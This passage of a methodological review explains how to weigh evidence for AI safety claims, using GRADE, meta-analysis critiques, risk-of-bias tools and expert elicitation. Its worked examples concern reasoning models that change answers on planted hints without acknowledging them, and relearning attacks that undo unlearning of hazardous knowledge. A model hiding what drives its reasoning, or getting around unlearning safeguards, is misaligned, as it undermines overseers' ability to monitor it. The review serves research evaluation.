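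The intervention adds more than the repeated hint test because its errors are independent. Two hint tests with independent errors would add even more, so varying the design helps here only by making errors independent.

The example also assumes that both experiments bear on the same hypothesis. Zaman and Srivastava showed that reasoning can help cause an answer without mentioning the hint. If the hypothesis were only that the model fails to mention hints, the intervention would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so its apparent agreement with the hint test would add almost no evidence.

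### When repeating a test is better

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail. In their model, a test is either reliable or produces random results, and nobody knows which. A second positive result from the same test makes it more likely that the test is reliable, so it can support the hypothesis more strongly than a positive result from a different test whose reliability is equally uncertain.

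A simplified version shows how. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, it gives a positive result 10% of the time, whatever the truth. If one test gives two positive results, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 26

If two separate tests give one positive result each, it is:

[(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1)]² = 12.25

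Repetition does better here because an unreliable test would produce two positive results in a row only 1% of the time. If an unreliable test gave positive results half the time, the ratios would be 2 for the repeated test and 2.25 for separate tests, so separate tests would do slightly better.

François Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) objected that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If the unreliable test in the example repeats its first mistake, the second result adds no evidence, and the likelihood ratio for the repeated test falls from 26 to 3.5, while the ratio for two separate tests stays at 12.25. Claveau found that the thesis holds when researchers compare fully independent sources with fully dependent ones of this kind, but not for every intermediate degree of independence.

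Judge models seem closer to Claveau's version. In Zhang and Martinez's main experiment, repeated ratings of the same answer had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so a judge that made a mistake once would often make it again. When a claim depends on such judges, a different kind of experiment will usually be more informative than repeating the same one.

### Stegenga's criticism of meta-analysis

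The philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2011) argues in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* that meta-analysis leaves more room for judgement than it seems to. Analysts must decide which studies to include, which outcomes to use, how to measure effects and how to weight the results. They can reasonably make different choices and reach contradictory conclusions from the same evidence. Stegenga argues that a method that allows this does not constrain people's beliefs as an objective method should.

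Ten decisions with two reasonable options each would allow 1,024 different analyses. Even one decision can change the result substantially, as when the choice of classifier moved the typical acknowledgement rate of the 12 models from 70% to 88%.

Researchers have this freedom before the meta-analysis begins, when they choose how to label their data. Messing cites a re-evaluation in which varying the language model and prompt led to incorrect conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses tested. A researcher who chose the settings deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

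Preregistration requires reviewers to publish their choices before they see the results, so they cannot try several analyses and keep the one they like. This works best when reviewers do not already know the main studies, which is hard to arrange in a small field. Preregistration does not make the choices correct, however, and two teams could preregister different rules and still disagree.

Sensitivity analysis addresses that disagreement more directly. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to repeat a meta-analysis with reasonable alternatives to any decision that could affect the findings. If every version gives a result in the same direction, Stegenga's objection has little force for that claim. If the results conflict, readers can see which decision is responsible. Someone still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, but that question is narrower than whether the whole synthesis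 is right, and critics can test it by running their own version.

Stegenga prefers the approach of the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who weighed several kinds of evidence for causation, including the strength of an association, its consistency and whether there is a plausible mechanism. Reviewers using this approach can consider evidence that a meta-analysis leaves out, such as an intervention on a model's reasoning. But it has no rule for weighing a strong association against a doubtful mechanism, so it relies at least as much on the reviewer's judgement. Stegenga's criticism of meta-analysis is a good reason not to treat one pooled number as conclusive, but a weaker reason to abandon pooling, because an explicit calculation lets other people change a disputed choice and see how that affects the result. In AI safety, they can do that fully only if the original teams release their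 models' outputs, because a new judge needs the original answers to score.

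## Grading the evidence: risk of bias and GRADE

A meta-analysis can produce a precise estimate from badly designed studies, so reviewers also grade the evidence they combine. A risk-of-bias assessment covers one result from one study, such as the 25% acknowledgement rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GRADE covers the whole body of evidence for one claim, such as "most reasoning models acknowledge hints".

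### Risk of bias in one study

Risk-of-bias tools divide a study's possible flaws into domains. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, list the main flaws for a randomised trial. Doctors may have known which treatment the next patient would get and steered some patients towards or away from it. Patients or assessors may have known who received which treatment. Many patients may have dropped out, or the researchers may have reported only some outcomes. The reviewer then rates the result as having a low risk of bias, some concerns or a high risk.

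Reviewers rate the risk of bias for each result separately because a flaw can matter for one outcome and not for another. An assessor who knows which drug a patient took will still record a death correctly, but may score the patient's pain too favorably. In a hint test, a simple program can check whether the model changed its answer, but a judge model has to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate therefore has a higher risk of bias than the rate of changed answers.

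Some reviewers used to give points for each domain and use the total as a study's weight in a meta-analysis. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni and colleagues (1999) applied 25 published scoring scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, only the low-quality trials favoured the newer form, while with seven others only the high-quality trials did. With the remaining 12, high- and low-quality trials gave similar results. A reviewer's conclusion could therefore depend on the choice of scale.

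A total quality score also hides which flaws a study has. Suppose an instruction raises the rate at which models acknowledge hints by 5 percentage points. One study scores 9 out of 10 for quality, but its only flaw is a judge model that overcounts acknowledgements when the instruction is present, so it finds an increase of 25 points. Another scores 7 because it lacks public code, a named model version and a registered plan, and it finds an increase of 5 points. If the studies are the same size, their plain average is 15 points. Weighting by quality gives (9 × 25 + 7 × 5)/16 = 16.25 points, which is further from the truth. It would be better to show the result with and without the study that used the faulty judge.

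### How GRADE works

GRADE defines certainty as how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies start at low, because people who received a treatment may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed risk-of-bias tool for non-randomised studies, may start at high instead, but Schünemann and colleagues expect them to lower the rating two levels, to low, in almost every case.

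There are five reasons to lower the rating.

| Reason | Example in medicine | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Surgeons rate their own patients' recovery | A judge model misses acknowledgements in long texts |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree widely and nobody can explain why | Two teams report 39% and 74.8% for the same model |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled mostly people with diabetes, but the question is about everyone with heart disease | A small open model stands in for a frontier model |
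| Imprecision | The interval includes both a real benefit and a real harm | Three models give a prediction interval from 1% to 99% |
| Publication bias | All the published studies are small and industry-funded | Only a method's inventors have published tests of it |

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but no rating can fall below very low. A few flawed studies do not necessarily lower the rating. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, 2025), the decision depends on how much weight the studies with a high risk of bias carry and whether their results differ from those of the sounder studies.

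Reviewers need to decide what they are rating before they can judge imprecision, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice a separate step. For example, the Wilson interval for the share of models that acknowledge hints more often than not ran from 65% to 99%. That is precise enough for the claim that more than half of models do so, but not for the claim that more than 80% do.

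Reviewers can also raise a rating, usually for non-randomised studies. One reason is a large effect, such as a risk that more than doubles or falls by more than half. Observational studies found that bicycle helmets cut the odds of a head injury by 69%, and Schünemann and colleagues suggest rating that finding as moderate certainty. Another reason is a dose-response pattern. In observational studies of the painkiller rofecoxib, the risk of cardiovascular events was 1.33 times as high at doses below 25 mg a day and 2.19 times as high at doses above that. The last reason is that the likely biases would have pushed the result the other way. Doctors suspected that the diabetes drug metformin caused a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a related drug did, so they were probably quick to report it. Very large studies still found no association, which makes that result more believable.

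The final certainty rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and the same trials can earn different ratings for different outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. Certainty was high for blood clots without symptoms, where the risk fell from 10 to 1 per 1,000 passengers. It was moderate for inflamed surface veins, because the confidence interval did not rule out a small increase in risk. It was low for swollen legs, because nobody had validated the swelling score and the people recording it knew who had worn stockings.

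### Agreement between raters, and later results

GRADE requires a lot of judgement, so two raters may disagree. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had 25 people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that developed GRADE. All of them had just done two training exercises. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, found a reliability of 0.56 when pairs of researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence with an American version of GRADE.

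Readers should also be able to judge from a rating how likely a finding is to hold up in new studies. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews with their later updates.

| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
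| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty findings were clearly more stable than the rest, but stability hardly differed among the three lower ratings. The number of separate limitations predicted stability better. Results stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

Gartlehner and colleagues had found less support even for the top rating. Only 71% to 76% of their high-grade estimates stayed stable, depending on the definition, although experts expected at least 86%. Under the strictest definition, 54% of the lowest-grade estimates also stayed stable, though experts expected at most 33%. When one estimate stayed stable and another changed, the stable one had the higher grade with a probability of 0.56 to 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The study had only 17 high-grade estimates, so its figures for that group are uncertain and do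 not flatly contradict the 93%.

*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), another study of updated Cochrane reviews, found that low and very low ratings had about twice the odds of changing later. Effect estimates did not differ systematically between upgraded and downgraded evidence. All of these studies measure stability, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, as it would be if every new hint test used the same faulty judge model.

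### A review of 2,289 reports on routing

Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues applied these tools to machine learning in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (November 2026), which covers *routing*, the methods an AI system uses to decide which of its parts should handle an input. A router may choose among specialised blocks inside one model (the token scale), among whole models (the query scale) or among agents that share a larger job (the task scale). They selected 2,289 reports from 13,884 records, and 81% of the selected reports were from 2025 or 2026.

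No standard risk-of-bias tool existed for papers of this kind, so the reviewers built one with six domains. They used it to assess each paper's own claim to improve on its baselines, the methods chosen for comparison.

| Domain | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Whether the comparison was fair, for instance in computing budget | 72% adequate, 12% at high risk |
| Variability | Repeated runs, random seeds or intervals | 25% reported any |
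| Completeness | Whether the report gives both quality and efficiency | 27% at high risk |
| Attribution | Whether the authors removed, replaced or randomised the router to test its effect | 85% at low risk |
| Evaluation data | Whether test questions may have leaked into training | 95% of reports that used pretrained language models did not address it |
| Reproducibility | Whether others can repeat the work | 43% linked to code or a system |

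The overall risk-of-bias judgement uses only three domains: baselines, completeness and attribution. Of the 2,184 reports with an empirical comparison, 51% were rated low risk, 10% some concerns and 38% high risk. Mai and colleagues justify leaving out the other domains on the grounds that these three bear directly on the comparison. But if a low rating had also required repeated runs or intervals, at most about a quarter of the reports could have received one.

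Automated tools appear to have done most of this rating. In a pilot on 48 reports, two automated evaluations agreed on 77% of overall judgements (kappa 0.66). The human authors later checked a sample of 60. In *GUEST*, their guidelines for using AI in software-engineering reviews, Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026) recommend instead that people assess the risk of bias and AI only check their work. They point out that many types of study in the field have no agreed risk-of-bias tool, so nobody can consistently measure how well an AI does the assessment.

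The reports used 228 named benchmarks and 81 metrics, so Mai and colleagues did not pool their effects. Following the SWiM guideline, they counted the directions of effects instead, and calculated the share of reports in each of 20 families of methods that claimed an improvement over their own baseline. Unreported outcomes were a serious problem for these counts. About 94% of reports gave a direction for quality, 74% for computation and only 37% for response time. For soft selection, which blends several components instead of choosing among them, 43% of the reports that gave a result for computation claimed a saving, but the share falls to 22% when reports that gave no result are included.

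The best-supported comparison was at the token scale. Reports on soft or merged methods claimed better quality more often than reports on the standard method (92% against 79%), and lower computation less often (43% against 61%). Neither direction changed when Mai and colleagues excluded the 839 reports at high risk of bias. A broader pattern across the 20 families was less robust. Families whose reports claimed better quality more often tended to claim savings less often, but this correlation shrank from −0.54 to −0.13 among reports that named a journal or conference.

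| Finding | Certainty |
|---|---|
| Most routers choose components outright instead of blending them | Moderate |
| At the token scale, soft methods more often claim better quality and less often claim savings | Low |
| The same pattern holds at the query scale | Very low |
| The same trade-off holds across all 20 families | Very low |
| Remedies used at one scale would work at another | Very low |

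Every comparative claim about performance was rated low or very low, mainly because researchers chose the baselines for their own reports and often left out half of the trade-off. The starting level is less clear, because it is low for comparative claims in the methods section but high for all claims in the notes to the ratings. The ratings fit a high start. The token-scale comparison lost one level for risk of bias and one for indirectness and was rated low, but it would have been rated very low if it had started at low.

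### Confidence labels as a simpler alternative

Ulurmak and Kurban, who rejected vote counting for their survey, gave each study a confidence label of high, moderate or low. High generally means peer-reviewed methods or sufficiently detailed reporting. Moderate covers useful studies with limitations, such as being a preprint or covering a narrow range of models, and low covers background material. They describe the labels as aids for comparison, not formal certainty grades.

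Their rules for recording results suit safety research well. For an attack on a model, they noted the target, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. If a paper left those details out, they recorded only a narrower claim, and they did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts was unclear. GRADE reviewers could adopt this rule unchanged, since it keeps a result from counting towards a claim it didn't test.

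The labels describe studies, so they are less useful for deciding how far to trust a particular claim. Ten high-confidence studies can still contradict one another or rely on the same judge. Giving credit for peer review is also risky if journals and conferences favor positive results. Mai and colleagues found claims of better quality in 79% of reports with a named venue and 74% of preprints, and the difference remained after they adjusted for scale and year.

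Both approaches need information that many papers leave out. Bean and colleagues (2025), whose review Ulurmak and Kurban cite, found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark articles they examined. At that rate, there is a 42% chance that five articles picked at random would all lack both. Without an uncertainty estimate, a GRADE rater has no interval for judging imprecision and must either reconstruct one from the number of test questions or lower the rating.

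### Grading the two disputed claims

The following ratings by two imaginary raters, A and B, illustrate the method. Both raters are careful and know the experiments described earlier.

The claim "reasoning models usually acknowledge hints that change their answers" needs a threshold. Suppose the two raters take it to mean that most current reasoning models acknowledge the hint in more than half of such cases. An acknowledgement rate is not a treatment effect, but evidence about it need not start at low certainty. Schünemann and colleagues accept that a large series of representative patients can give high-certainty evidence of how often a colonoscopy perforates the colon, so both raters start at high certainty.

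- Risk of bias: Young had no human labels, and the classifiers disagreed badly on some types of hint. Both raters take off one level.
- Inconsistency: Young's Sonnet judge put 11 of 12 models above half, but Chen and colleagues reported 25% and 39% for two models. Rater A thinks a stricter judge probably explains the gap and has already penalised the labels. Rater B takes off a level because nobody has shown what explains it.
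- Indirectness: The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, multiple-choice questions and planted hints. Both take off one level.
- Imprecision: Rater A uses Young's 11 of 12, whose interval stays above 50%. Rater B adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses the older score for DeepSeek-R1, which makes it 10 of 13. That interval runs from just under 50% to 92%, so Rater B takes off another level.
- Publication bias: Teams might prefer to publish either alarming or reassuring results, and neither rater takes anything off.

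Rater A grades the certainty of the evidence as low, and Rater B grades it as very low. Relabelling both sets of answers with both judges would settle much of the raters' disagreement.

The other claim, "current unlearning withstands modest further training", is false if it covers every method in use, because retraining reversed most of RMU's effect. The raters therefore grade two narrower claims. One is that RMU fails on the kinds of open model researchers have tested. Three teams found this, one of them with only five training examples. Rater A sees no reason to lower the rating. Rater B lowers it one level because some of the recovered accuracy may come from the model getting better at the multiple-choice format.

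The more hopeful claim is that the newer MCU method keeps at least half of its effect after retraining on some of the forgotten facts. Xiao and colleagues' results support this, since retraining restored only 20% of the model's original margin over guessing on cybersecurity questions. But the team that invented the method also chose the attacks used to test it. Rater A takes off one level for this, and Rater B takes off two, because RepNoise had looked strong until other researchers searched harder for training settings that broke it. Both take off another level for indirectness, because the model scored 65.1% on MMLU, far below the strongest models, and a multiple-choice test stands in for the ability to carry out a cyberattack. Rater B also suspects that a team whose new method failed would not have published the result.

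| | Most reasoning models acknowledge hints (A / B) | RMU fails (A / B) | MCU lasts (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High / High | High / High | High / High |
| Risk of bias | −1 / −1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / −2 |
| Inconsistency | 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Indirectness | −1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
| Imprecision | 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Publication bias | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Illustrative rating | Low / Very low | High / Moderate | Low / Very low |

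GRADE is a poor fit for worst-case claims. Its guidance is to record no inconsistency when only one study exists, so MCU is not marked down for inconsistency. If three more teams attacked it and one succeeded, the rating could fall for inconsistency, although one successful attack should be enough to reject the claim.

### Do clinical starting levels fit experiments on models?

GRADE's starting levels reflect a problem that many AI experiments do not have. If doctors give a new drug to their healthier patients, those patients may recover faster for reasons unrelated to the drug, and randomisation prevents this. A doctor cannot observe the same patient with and without the drug from the same starting point, but a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without a hint. A rule that starts only randomised trials at high certainty would start this experiment at low, even though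 the experiment controls for differences between subjects better than most trials do.

Starting evidence at low can also leave most ratings clustered at the bottom of the scale. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of 42 earlier reviews, started all of them at low because none included randomised trials. Nine stayed at low and 33 fell to very low. Reviews of social policy have a similar pattern. In Lian, Wang and colleagues' *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, most reviews did not use GRADE, and those that did mainly gave low or very low ratings. If nearly everything in a field gets one of the bottom two ratings, those ratings do little to help a reader choose between claims.

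The objection is right about controlled experiments, but it does not justify starting every AI study at high certainty. Mai and colleagues compared families of routing methods that different teams had tested with different baselines, models and budgets, so the results could differ for many reasons besides the method. The same problem arises in drug studies when doctors choose who gets the drug, so starting at low certainty would be reasonable. Reviewers could base the starting level on whether the researchers controlled the comparison, and state that level before they see the results.

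GRADE's indirectness criterion carries over from medicine to AI safety with little change. Under *Core GRADE 5* (2025), reviewers specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome they care about, and lower the rating if the studies differ from that target in ways likely to change the effect substantially. For an unlearning claim, the target population might be frontier models and the target outcome their ability to cause harm, while the studies might have used small open models and multiple-choice tests.

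Unlearning research offers direct evidence that such substitutions can change the result. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods erased late-added facts much more easily than facts from pretraining. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, but this growth may not continue in a model hundreds of times larger. Researchers can sometimes reduce indirectness by repeating an experiment at several model sizes, but usually only the developer can retrain a closed frontier model.

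### Low certainty and the decision to act

GRADE separates rating the certainty of evidence from making recommendations, which also depend on benefits, harms, costs and what people value. A doctor may reasonably recommend a cheap and safe treatment for a deadly disease even when the evidence for it is weak.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can become a way to avoid regulating it. They compare this with how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay rules. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because AI companies decide what outsiders can study. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents, document risk assessments and allow independent evaluation.

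California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a stricter view of the evidence needed when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in 2024. He objected to settling for a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". There is a real argument for this view, since rules cost money and can be hard to repeal, and a rule that relies on the wrong test may give false reassurance. If a law had required developers to use RMU, they could have complied and still released models whose dangerous knowledge came back after a little training.

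Casper and colleagues have the better case for rules that mainly produce evidence, because waiting for high certainty makes little sense when the rule would help provide it. Newsom's demand is more persuasive for rules that would block a release or prescribe a technical method. But low certainty does not favour inaction by default. In the illustration, the claim "Unlearning lasts" has the same low ratings whether a regulator wants to restrict a model or a developer wants to release it.

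A rough calculation can show when better evidence is worth waiting for. Suppose the phone company thinks there is a 5% to 50% chance that its unlearning will fail this year and the model will leak customers' addresses, which would cost $1 million. A filter on the model's outputs costs $10,000 and would stop 40% of leaks. It would save $20,000 to $200,000 on average, so it is worth buying even at the low end. With the filter in place, retraining the model from scratch without the addresses would save a further $30,000 to $300,000 on average. Retraining costs $150,000, so it is worthwhile only if the original chance of a leak was above 25%. The company should install the filter now and run a serious relearning test before it decides whether to retrain.

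## Structured expert judgement

The phone company in the last example needed a probability that its unlearning would fail within the year. No study could supply one, because the published relearning tests used different models, facts and attacker resources. Pooling studies this few or this indirect would answer the wrong question, and a low GRADE rating gives the company no number for its calculation. It can get a number by asking experts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, says this is usually done when data are scarce, the question concerns the future, or the system is too complex to model from first principles.

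Some questions are too uncertain even for structured expert judgement. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) distinguishes incomplete knowledge, which experts can help to reduce, from ignorance, where nobody can give even a plausible range. An expert can reasonably estimate how often next year's models will acknowledge hints. Experts are much closer to ignorance about the chance that someone will invent an entirely new kind of attack on unlearned models, so a panel's estimate of it would have little evidence to support it.

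### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which a facilitator sends every expert the same briefing material, and each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the answers agree and differ, including the arguments for unusual ones. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

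The IDEA protocol is a shorter version of Delphi that allows open discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

- Investigate: each expert studies the material and answers privately.
- Discuss: the experts see one another's answers and talk about why they differ.
- Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
- Aggregate: the analyst combines the final answers mathematically, often by averaging them.

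The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

IDEA asks for each quantity in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level, such as 90%, before comparing them:

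lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / confidence

upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / confidence

Suppose an expert thinks a model will acknowledge 65% of hints, gives a range from 40% to 80%, and is 70% confident in that range. The converted range runs from 33% to 84%. The conversion is only a convention, and it can produce impossible values, such as a rate above 100%, which the analyst must cut off.

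### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert states three values that, in the expert's judgement, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

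The calibration score shows whether the true answers fall into the four ranges about as often as the expert implied. If N is the number of questions, pₖ the stated probability of range k and sₖ the share of true answers that fell into it, then:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is therefore a P value, and a high score means that the results are compatible with what the expert said.

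An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. If rₖ is the share of the background range that lies in range k, the information score is the average over all the questions of:

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

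An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the panel's combined answer the best score when that answer is scored on the calibration questions as if it came from one more expert.

In this invented example, three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate what percentage of hints a new model will acknowledge. For simplicity, the background range is always 0% to 100% and the cut-off is 0.05.

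| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 2.1 | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Performance weight | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three values for the new model | 20%, 55%, 85% | 25%, 40%, 60% | 80%, 88%, 95% |
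| Probability that the rate exceeds 50% | 56% | 28% | 97% |

Five of the ten true answers fell into each of A's two middle ranges, so T is 20 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 2.1. On a typical question, A's three values were 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives an information score of 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.3) = 0.23. C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, and C should have expected one to do so.

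With equal weights, the panel puts the chance that the new model acknowledges more than half of its hints at 60%. Performance weights lower this to 45% because C no longer counts. Calibration affects the weights far more than information here, since A's calibration score is about 300 times C's, while C's information score is five times A's.

With only ten questions, a single answer can change these weights a lot. If one of the two answers below B's lowest value had fallen into the next range instead, B's calibration score would have been 0.31 and B's weight would have risen from 39% to 67%.

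### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

An early comparison across 45 studies favoured Cooke's method, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with the comparison. It judged each method by the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's method also uses to weight experts. It also used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, so it could not show how well the weights would work on new questions.

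Cross-validation fixes the second problem by using some calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents results for 62 studies as clear support for performance weights. However, those results still use the combined score and come from Cooke.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports two less favourable findings on Cooke's method. Clemen found in 2008 that it produced more informative but less well calibrated answers than weighting experts equally, and Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two methods performed similarly. While planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues compared both methods with a third, in which the experts discuss the evidence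 and agree on what an impartial observer would believe. The third method did best, and all three beat the individual experts, but the comparison used only one panel.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, measured prediction errors on 580 calibration questions answered by 530 experts. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on a plain average of their medians by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance increased the improvement to 65%. If these figures are reductions in error, performance weights removed about a third of the remaining error, but most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and using them, which requires no calibration questions. A preprint of the study, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), reported the two improvements as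 29% and 58%.

Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off may be the weak part of the method. With eight simulated experts and 20 calibration questions, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cut-off, performance weights ranged from about 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. The real studies that Calleo re-examined had a median of only ten calibration questions, and 75% of their 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

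Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to distinguish between experts whose calibration differs by 0.1. AI safety panels rarely have even ten good calibration questions, so equal weights are a sensible default. A panel with 20 or more such questions could reasonably try performance weights without a cut-off and report the results alongside those from equal weights.

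### Expert panels on AI risk

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate risk from benchmark results. The scenario was a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The experts saw five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its language model could solve.

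The workshop lasted two hours. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They gave a single probability instead of IDEA's four-part answer. Their estimates implied that the language models of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

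That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. These are the individual estimates for the fourth exercise:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| After discussion | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of building real malware. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25, so the five final answers seem to reflect two opinions.

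*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step and the damage they cause. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. This model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked for about 50 estimates, each with a four-part answer and written reasons. The experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

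To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and simulated the attack using only that expert's estimates. All nine were equally likely to be picked, so this is a form of equal weighting. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who overestimates one step may overestimate the others too. Mixing estimates from different experts would let such errors cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.

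The study had no calibration questions, so the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check measures how consistently experts express doubt, not how accurate they are. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five capability levels.

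Language models playing five imaginary experts supplied the estimates for the other eight attack models. When the team compared human and language-model estimates for the ransomware model, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The factors are multiplied together, so three factors that are each half as large make the total risk one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models'. The team advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

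### Language models as panel members

In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts in a Delphi panel. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the rates of other agents, and asked it to predict the missing one. Each panel had five imaginary experts, all run on either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. The panels' predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 or below.

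The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The five imaginary experts also gave similar answers. In a rerun of the ransomware study, answers from different characters on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 points after the characters saw a summary of one another's answers. Answers from the same character on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel that uses one language model is therefore close to a single expert, whatever characters the model plays.

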